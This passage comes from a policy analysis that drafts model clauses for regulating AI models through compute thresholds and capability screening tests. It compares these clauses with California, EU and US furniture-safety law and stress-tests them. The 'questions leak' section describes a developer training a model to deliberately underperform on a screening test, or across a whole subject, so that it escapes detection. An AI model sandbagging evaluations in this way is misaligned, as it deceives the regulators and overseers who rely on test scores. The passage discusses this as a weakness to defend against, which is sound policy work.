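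Comparing a weaker model with a cleared one avoids a second expensive study. But a start-up with a genuinely new model may have to pay for a full evaluation, and a $500,000 evaluation would take 5% of a $10 million budget. The legislature could have the regulator cover this cost for small companies whose models turn out to be harmless.

#### Clause 6: models below the line

> The regulator may designate a model that has reached neither the compute figure nor the cut-off if evidence, such as an incident or independent research, shows that the model probably has covered capabilities. The regulator must send the developer its reasons, allow 14 days for a reply and decide within 14 days after that. In an emergency, the regulator may apply the duties at once for up to 30 days.

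Under this clause the regulator has to prove its case, because the developer has done nothing to trigger the law. The clause covers specialised models that a general test would miss, such as one that is excellent at virology and ordinary at everything else. It resembles the Commission's power to designate models, which CSIS contrasts with the high compute, cost and revenue thresholds in American bills.

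#### Clause 7: review

> Every six months the regulator must publish how many models the test flagged, how many of those a full evaluation cleared, and the results of full evaluations of at least ten models chosen at random from those that passed. Within 30 days it must revise the test or explain why no revision is needed. Anyone may propose a different test, and the regulator must answer within 120 days.

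This clause gives one body both a review date and the power to change the test. California requires a yearly review but doesn't let it change the test, while the European Commission has that power with no date for using it. A court can also review the body's decision more easily if the body has published its reason.

The petition comes from STURDY, which lets anyone propose a new test that properly accounts for a dresser's safety features and gives the CPSC 120 days to assess the proposal. STURDY also bars the CPSC from starting wider revisions on its own initiative until five years after the act. That wait may be tolerable for dressers, but if AI efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of almost 8,000 in five years.

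#### Clause 8: if there is no usable test

> If no published standard meets clause 4 within 12 months, the regulator must write its own evaluation within the next six months. If no evaluation is in force after 18 months, the compute figure falls to a third of its value, and does so again each year, but not below 10^24 FLOP. If more than half of the models screened in a six-month period reach the cut-off, the regulator must replace the questions or raise the cut-off within six months. If the questions leak, the compute figure applies as well until new questions are in force.

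The duty to write its own test follows STURDY's one-year fallback. The falling figure adapts Anderljung and colleagues' suggestion of a threshold that adjusts automatically. It would drop to about 3.3 × 10^24 after 18 months and 1.1 × 10^24 a year later, more slowly than efficiency seems to be improving. Large developers would have a reason to want a good test soon, because without one, more of their ordinary models would be covered each year.

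Whether a test counts as saturated depends on the share of models that reach the cut-off, because a test that flags most models would send too many of them for full evaluation.

#### Clause 9: transition

> A new method or cut-off takes effect 180 days after publication. For models already in training on that date, the earlier version continues to apply for up to a year. Before training starts, a developer may ask the regulator which version will apply and whether the developer has duties during training. The regulator must answer within 30 days.

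Without this clause, a developer could plan a model under one test and have to finish it under another. STURDY also delays revised requirements by 180 days, and the dresser rule exempted furniture made before it took effect. The one-year limit stops a developer from starting a nominal training run just before the change and keeping the old test for years.

#### Clause 10: legislative control and expiry

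> The regulator must send each new method or cut-off to the legislature, which may reject it before it takes effect. Each adopted evaluation expires after three years unless the regulator renews it and publishes its reasons. If no evaluation is in force, clause 2 applies again.

Without a legislative veto, the regulator could widen or narrow the law without any elected body having a say. EU delegated acts are subject to a similar veto. In the United States, one house of Congress cannot constitutionally cancel a regulation, so both houses have to pass a resolution, which the president can veto. The same procedure applied to the dresser rule. Only the evaluation expires, so opponents can't end the law by blocking a renewal vote.

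### Two models, two rules

Suppose a company distils a model with 50 billion parameters and trains it on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP and costs about $8 million at the prices used earlier. The model scores 78% on a screening evaluation with a cut-off of 60%, and a full evaluation would show that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

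A second company trains a model with a trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens. Training takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP and costs about $280 million, but it goes badly and the model scores 31%. A full evaluation would find nothing dangerous.

| | Bare 10^26 rule | Model provision, before a test exists | Model provision, with a test in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, capable model | Exempt | Exempt unless the regulator designates it | Covered after screening |
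| Expensive, mediocre model | Covered | Covered until the developer rebuts the presumption | Notice and security during training, then exempt |

The bare rule misclassifies both models. The low-compute model used about a seventeenth of the compute needed for coverage, so its developer would not have to tell the state that it exists. The developer of the high-compute model has all the duties for as long as it offers the model, because the rule doesn't let it rebut coverage.

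With a test in force, the provision handles both models correctly. The cheap model's developer used more than 10^24 FLOP in training, so it has to submit the model for screening. The model's score of 78% is too far above the cut-off to be explained by sampling error, so the developer must protect the model during a full evaluation. The expensive model's developer has to notify the regulator and guard against theft during training, but those duties end when the score comes back. The regulator might still choose the model for a random check.

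The provision works less well before a test exists. The regulator would have to notice the cheap model from its published scores and designate it, which takes up to 28 days unless the regulator uses the emergency power. If the developer publishes the model's parameters before then, designation will be too late to recall the copies. The expensive model's developer can rebut the presumption once another developer's stronger model has passed a full evaluation. Otherwise, it must pay for a full evaluation of its own model, which costs less than 0.2% of the training cost.

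Both kinds of model exist. GPT-4.5 is above 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate but scores well below o3, and most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models are below 10^26 FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish later clarified that the Claude compute figures include reinforcement learning, which brings them closer to California's count than the first reports suggested. A reply to the post points out that the statement covers only "most" of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more compute.

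The bare rule would do better in one case, where the expensive model has a dangerous skill that the screen didn't test. The bare rule would cover that model by accident, while the provision would probably exempt it and the random checks would probably miss it. A legislature worried about unknown dangers in very large models could require a full evaluation of any model above a high compute threshold, such as 10^27 FLOP, whatever its screening score.

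### Stress tests

#### The standard is late

The compute figure in clause 2 applies from the first day, so the public has a law in force even if the coverage test is delayed. After a year, clause 8 gives the regulator the job of writing the test, and it can start from NIST's guide to automated benchmarks or Hobbhahn and colleagues' study for the Commission. STURDY's 60-day limit would be unrealistic for AI, since no committee has a nearly finished coverage test. Even an 18-month limit may produce a hasty one. Clause 4 would keep a bad test out, but the law would then rely on the compute figure for longer, and efficient models would be covered only if designated.

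#### The questions leak

Suppose a developer has recorded 65% of the question pool and trains its next model to fail those questions. A model able to answer 70% of the pool would then score about 25% on it. If the evaluator gave the model 100 newly written questions, it would score around 70%, and the difference would expose the cheating. Clause 3 lets new questions take effect in 30 days, and clause 8 restores the compute figure in the meantime.

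A developer could instead train the model to do badly in the whole subject, so that it scores poorly on both old and new questions. The random full evaluations in clause 7 might detect this, because specialists can retrain a model to recover hidden skills, but at 20 checks a year most such models would go undetected. The clauses also don't help against a leak that nobody notices.

#### Companies capture the committee

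The regulator sets the cut-off and can reject the committee's method, so a weak standard doesn't automatically become law. Condition (a) in clause 4 is the main protection, because if a committee wrote a test that left out tools or limited reasoning too tightly, the test would probably fail to flag some of the reference models. The regulator would also have to publish which models the test flags before adopting it, and independent researchers could propose a better test under clause 7.

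A captured regulator is a harder problem because it decides which full evaluations to accept, and therefore which models are in the reference group. The legislature can also weaken the law. The dresser standard, which Trumka called a rule that industry wrote for itself, replaced the CPSC's stricter rule because Congress had required the CPSC to adopt any standard that met the list of requirements.

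#### The regulator never acts

This has nearly happened at the CPSC. President Trump removed three commissioners in May 2025, and a fourth resigned in August after voting to transfer almost all of the commission's powers to its acting chairman, according to Mondaq's *CPSC notification requirements, recalls and recent enforcement actions*. No court had ruled on whether the transfer was legal when Mondaq's guide appeared. Product Safety Letter reports that the powers included decisions on revised standards. The commission did not regain its quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act, until 8 September 2026, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). For more than a year, every decision to accept or reject a new edition therefore depended on one official's disputed authority.

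Under the model provision, the compute threshold falls without anyone's approval. The model in the example that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore be covered after 18 months of inaction. Courts could order the regulator to meet its deadlines, and developers could appeal if it failed to rule on their evidence.

But a court cannot write a capability test or supply experts to run one. The falling figure would also cover more harmless models each year, with nobody competent to exempt them. The Tony Blair Institute says Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was less effective because it never became the independent body it was supposed to be. Naming the regulator in the statute and guaranteeing its budget would reduce the risk of a similar failure, although a later legislature could still cut that budget.

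#### A developer needs to know before training

Before training, a developer can check whether it plans to exceed 10^25 FLOP and whether its last model reached the cut-off. The early duties in clause 2 depend on these two facts, and clause 9 entitles the developer to a written answer within 30 days. The developer also knows which test it will face, unless training runs for more than a year after a change to the test.

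A developer cannot know a model's score before training it. Forecasts from smaller models usually help, but some abilities seem to appear abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero in arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. If they are right, better scoring would make the jumps easier to predict.

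The clause does not cover a new company that trains its first very capable model with less than 10^25 FLOP. Such a company has no earlier score and no duty to guard the model during training, so a thief could take the model before anyone had screened it. Lowering the compute threshold for security duties to 10^24 FLOP would cover many of these companies, but it would also require hundreds of ordinary developers to protect models that nobody would want to steal.
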